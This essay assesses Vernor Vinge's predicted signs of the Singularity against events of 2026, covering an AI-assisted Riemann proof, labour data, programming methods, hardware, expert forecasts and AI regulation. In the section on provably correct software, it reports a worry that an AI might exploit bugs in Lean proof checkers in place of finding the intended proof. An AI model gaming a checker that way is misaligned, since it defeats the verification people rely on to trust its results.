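Alpöge guided the approach until, as he put it, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*). People may also have been able to solve the problem on their own, since Alessandro Masullo had drafted a different proof of some 900 pages without AI. Mathematicians are still working through it.

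Few people expected the result so soon. Williams reports that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated about an AI-assisted proof in 2050. In September OpenAI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the standard equations of fluid flow can develop a singularity in a finite time. It is one of the Millennium problems, which include the Riemann hypothesis and carry prizes of a million dollars each. According to Computational Complexity (2026), a blog on theoretical computer science, OpenAI wrote that solution in Lean too. Even so, experienced forecasters gave only a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year. Vinge had expected the Singularity to surprise even the researchers responsible, and this smaller event surprised most observers, although a 10% chance is not negligible.

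People disagree about how far such ability extends. Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, thinks the methods should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including the work of making better AI. Williams thinks the skill might stop at abstract subjects, so that AI could prove the hardest theorems and still struggle to plan a wedding. Both could be right, because AI research has many more tests with clear results than wedding planning does. The proof is strong evidence that machines have reached the highest level of one kind of intellectual work, but much weaker evidence about work in which computers can't check the answers.

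### Is research still short of people?

In 1998 Vinge suggested watching whether the most effective research organisations still suffered "crippling shortages" of scientists and engineers. If the shortages had ended, machines were presumably doing the work.

Vinge also liked what he called Edelson's Law, after Steve Edelson, which holds that the number of important insights that nobody is making grows exponentially. He thought this happened because human minds could not keep up with the growth of knowledge. Williams reports that OpenAI released 706 significant results in mathematics at once in October 2026, which suggests that there was a backlog of such insights.

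The evidence from AI companies is mixed. AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories, and by August 2026 it was doing about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development with only high-level supervision. But in June 2025 Sam Altman said that Meta had offered his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Companies make such offers only when good researchers are very scarce. AI may have eased the shortage since then, or it may have made the best researchers more valuable, because each can now direct many AI systems.

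In MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026), Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang report that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180%, but software releases by only 30%. Downloads did not rise to match. At the top of that range, each release involves more than twice as much coding as before. A likely reason is that people still decide what to build, review it and persuade others to use it. Vinge's sign about higher-level work is met here, since machines have taken over much of a skilled job, although the job's output has grown much less than the amount of coding.

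### The missing white-collar jobs

In 1993, Vinge predicted "true technological unemployment". His 1998 version is more useful because it could be proved wrong. It requires the unemployment to be persistent and "not just job slots moving to new sectors".

Axios's *1m+ missing jobs* (2026) describes a November report by RAISE US and the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market. The report found that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have had if the pre-pandemic trend had continued. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs.

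The fall is in the part of the economy where Vinge expected it, but total employment rose by 3.7 million over the same period. By his test, that looks more like jobs moving between sectors than lasting unemployment. The overall rise may be little comfort to the people affected if the new jobs pay less or need different skills.

The cause is also uncertain, and the report names AI only as a possible one. The decline began in April 2023, five months after the release of ChatGPT, when AI could do few whole jobs. Interest rates had risen steeply by then, and technology companies were reversing their pandemic hiring. However, the report finds that the gap comes from reduced hiring rather than layoffs, which is how employers might behave if they expected AI to do more of the work. The gap also depends on how one draws the trend it is measured against, so a continued fall in the actual number of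 jobs would be better evidence.

### Software that people train

Vinge's most successful sign concerns how people make software. In 1998 he wrote that he would bet on stagnation if programmers kept to deterministic methods, but that the Singularity was likely if they began to get results from powerful hardware through "non-deterministic, biological approaches". In that case, he wrote, the most powerful systems ten or fifteen years later might best be described in terms borrowed from animals. In 2003 he again named programming methods as one of the two most important trends to watch, along with progress on large software projects.

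Ten to fifteen years from 1998 is 2008 to 2013. In 2012 three researchers in Toronto entered a trained neural network in an image-recognition contest and won by a wide margin, which set off the boom in deep learning. Vinge (2005), in *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*, had named neural nets among the methods for which the hardware might at last be ready. He expected programming to become an exercise in evolution, embryology, teaching or sociology. "Teaching" fairly describes how developers now make language models, and "sociology" roughly describes managing teams of AI agents. He also foresaw that such software would waste far more computing power than the programmers of 2005 did.

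This prediction specified a method and a rough date, and it could easily have been wrong, since neural networks were out of fashion in 1998. Vinge offered the sign as evidence that programmers had escaped one obstacle, the difficulty of designing very complex systems by hand. It does not show that trained software must become more intelligent than people.

Vinge was less successful in predicting the future of programs that people can prove correct. In 2005 he guessed that these would remain confined to "extremely-constrained applications". *Riemann con leche* (Breitner 2026) describes a program that helped check the Riemann proof and comes with a proof of its own correctness. Breitner wrote it because AI models had become very good at finding bugs in Lean's checkers. Some people worried that an AI might exploit such a bug instead of finding the intended proof, though Breitner has not seen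 an agent try this without being told to.

Vinge thought people would come to trust unpredictable software with their lives, as they had trusted animals. Nobody had to trust the unpredictable system that wrote the Riemann proof, because very predictable systems checked it. Such checking works only when people can state exactly what they want, and few large projects outside mathematics begin with an exact statement.

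### The Age of Failed Dreams

In his 2007 talk, Vinge imagined that the Singularity had failed to happen and asked what people would have noticed. In his scenario, ambitious software projects are the first to fail, so badly that no amount of money can disguise it. Since nobody can make use of better chips, demand falls, and manufacturers stop improving them even though physics would allow it. Research that depends on new computers then stagnates. Vinge called this period the "Age of Failed Dreams", and pictured elderly nerds in 2040 wandering about and asking where the Singularity was.

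None of this has happened. Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026) gives the chipmaker's latest quarterly revenue as $115.8 billion, about twice that of a year earlier. Software has had spectacular failures, such as the faulty security update that crashed 8.5 million computers in July 2024 and grounded flights around the world. But Vinge had said to expect some disasters on the way to the Singularity too, so a failure is little evidence either way unless it reduces demand for hardware. In 1998 he suggested that the millennium bug might be the first example of the decline, but it caused few serious problems after extensive and expensive repairs.

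Hardware performance is still growing, but more slowly than before. In June 1993 the fastest computer on the TOP500 list, a ranking of supercomputers, performed about 60 billion calculations a second. The leader in June 2013 was some 570,000 times as fast, so the top speed had doubled about once a year. By November 2024 it had risen another 51-fold, doubling every two years. Vinge's pessimistic scenario, in which the performance curves flattened in the early 2000s, did not occur.

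His other warning sign was the half-serious law that the effectiveness of software grows only with the logarithm of hardware power. He admitted the law was "a bungle" as stated, because he had not said how to measure effectiveness. A chess program's progress could fit the law when measured by Elo rating but not when measured by its odds of winning, so no evidence could refute the law until somebody chose a measure.

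Vinge also sketched what might follow the Age of Failed Dreams, over tens of thousands of years. He drew each future as a path on a graph of technology against population, with no axis for time:

- In "A Return to MADness", the nuclear stand-off of the Cold War comes back, perhaps under environmental stress, and ends in a war that could destroy civilisation.
- In "The Golden Age", population declines peacefully until everyone can have a high standard of living. People live for centuries, and so take more care of the distant future.
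- In "The Wheel of Time", civilisation repeatedly collapses and recovers.

He feared that the third was much more plausible than the second. As remedies, he proposed research into longer lives and self-sufficient settlements away from Earth, so that one disaster could not kill everybody. These futures cover too long a period for anyone to choose between them on the evidence of 2026. They show that Vinge never thought of the Singularity as the main danger. He still considered it the most likely outcome that was not a catastrophe, and in 2018 he called it perhaps the only existential threat "with significant upside possibilities".

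### Four years left

Several people who follow AI closely gave new dates in October and November 2026. Their forecasts concern different events, most of them short of the one Vinge had in mind:

| Forecaster | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Shane Legg | "Minimal AGI", roughly an AI that can do the thinking people typically do | 65% before 2028 |
| Demis Hassabis | AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities | Two to three years from October 2026 |
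| Dwarkesh Patel | AI equal to the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Ege Erdil | An intelligence explosion that yields AI better than any human expert | About 20% before 2029 |
| Ege Erdil | Full automation | Median of 2040 |

Legg and Hassabis, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind, both expect AI to match people before Vinge's deadline. Their forecasts come from Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026) and The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026). For Vinge to be right as well, AI would then have to surpass people within a few years, and he did expect that step to be short.

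Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, has changed his forecast the most. Earlier in 2026 he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he says the speed of progress in mathematics was a major reason he changed his mind. His forecast therefore depends on whether success in mathematics carries over to other fields, on which Yudkowsky and Williams disagree. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, a decade after Vinge's range ends, but he gives a 20% chance of an early explosion, which leaves a real chance that Vinge's dates were right.

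The passage of time alone has made Vinge's deadline less likely to be met. Suppose that "surprised" meant a 5% chance of the event before 2005 and a 5% chance of it after 2030 or never, with the other 90% spread evenly over the 26 years from 2005 to 2030. Twenty-two of those years are almost over. The last four hold about 14% of the original probability, compared with 5% for later or never. Someone who had learned nothing since 1993 except that the Singularity had not yet happened would now give Vinge's deadline a chance of about 73%, down from 95% in 2005. But people have learned a great deal since 1993, and recent progress in AI raises that chance.

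### Has competition defeated restraint?

In the 1997 interview that More quotes, Vinge repeated his claim that competition would defeat restraint. He called laws and public disapproval "essentially futile" and said that "the law passers and the abstainers will be the losers". He had also argued in the 1993 essay that rules strict enough to make a superhuman machine safe would make it less capable, so competition would favour the more dangerous models.

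Some events of 2026 fit Vinge's claim well. In February Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). In September companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump. Six of them have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December, according to Reuters's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Neither step requires a company to give up any ability, so the accord hardly tests Vinge's claim.

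The accord's name bears on another of Vinge's signs. He expected the Singularity to loom larger over human affairs "till the notion becomes a commonplace". *What's In A Name?* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, explains that the American government now uses "Super Intelligence" as its term for all AI. That makes the idea commonplace, but the new label is not evidence of what the machines can do.

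Bills in Congress would go further. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three proposals, none of which is law. Each would let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model, and the SAFE AI Act would allow limits on how fast capabilities grow. Such limits would directly test Vinge's claim. But most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start, so even if Congress passed it in December 2026, they would not begin until mid-2028.

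Vinge's argument is strongest against a country or company that stops alone. If a limit binds everyone, nobody falls behind by keeping to it. OpenAI proposed shared limits on superintelligence on 30 November, and on the same day the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that people must always keep control of AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out his plan to use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, the disclosure of risks and independent checks.

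So far nobody has shown whether such an agreement can hold. Events have not contradicted Vinge's claim, but they have tested only a weaker form of it, because he meant it to hold even for governments in deadly fear, and governments are not yet that frightened.

Diplomacy may be too slow to provide the stronger test before 2030. In November, governments at a United Nations conference in Geneva agreed to start developing rules for autonomous weapons, a much narrower subject. They had been discussing it for 13 years, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). Experts now have two more years to write a text, which may not be binding.
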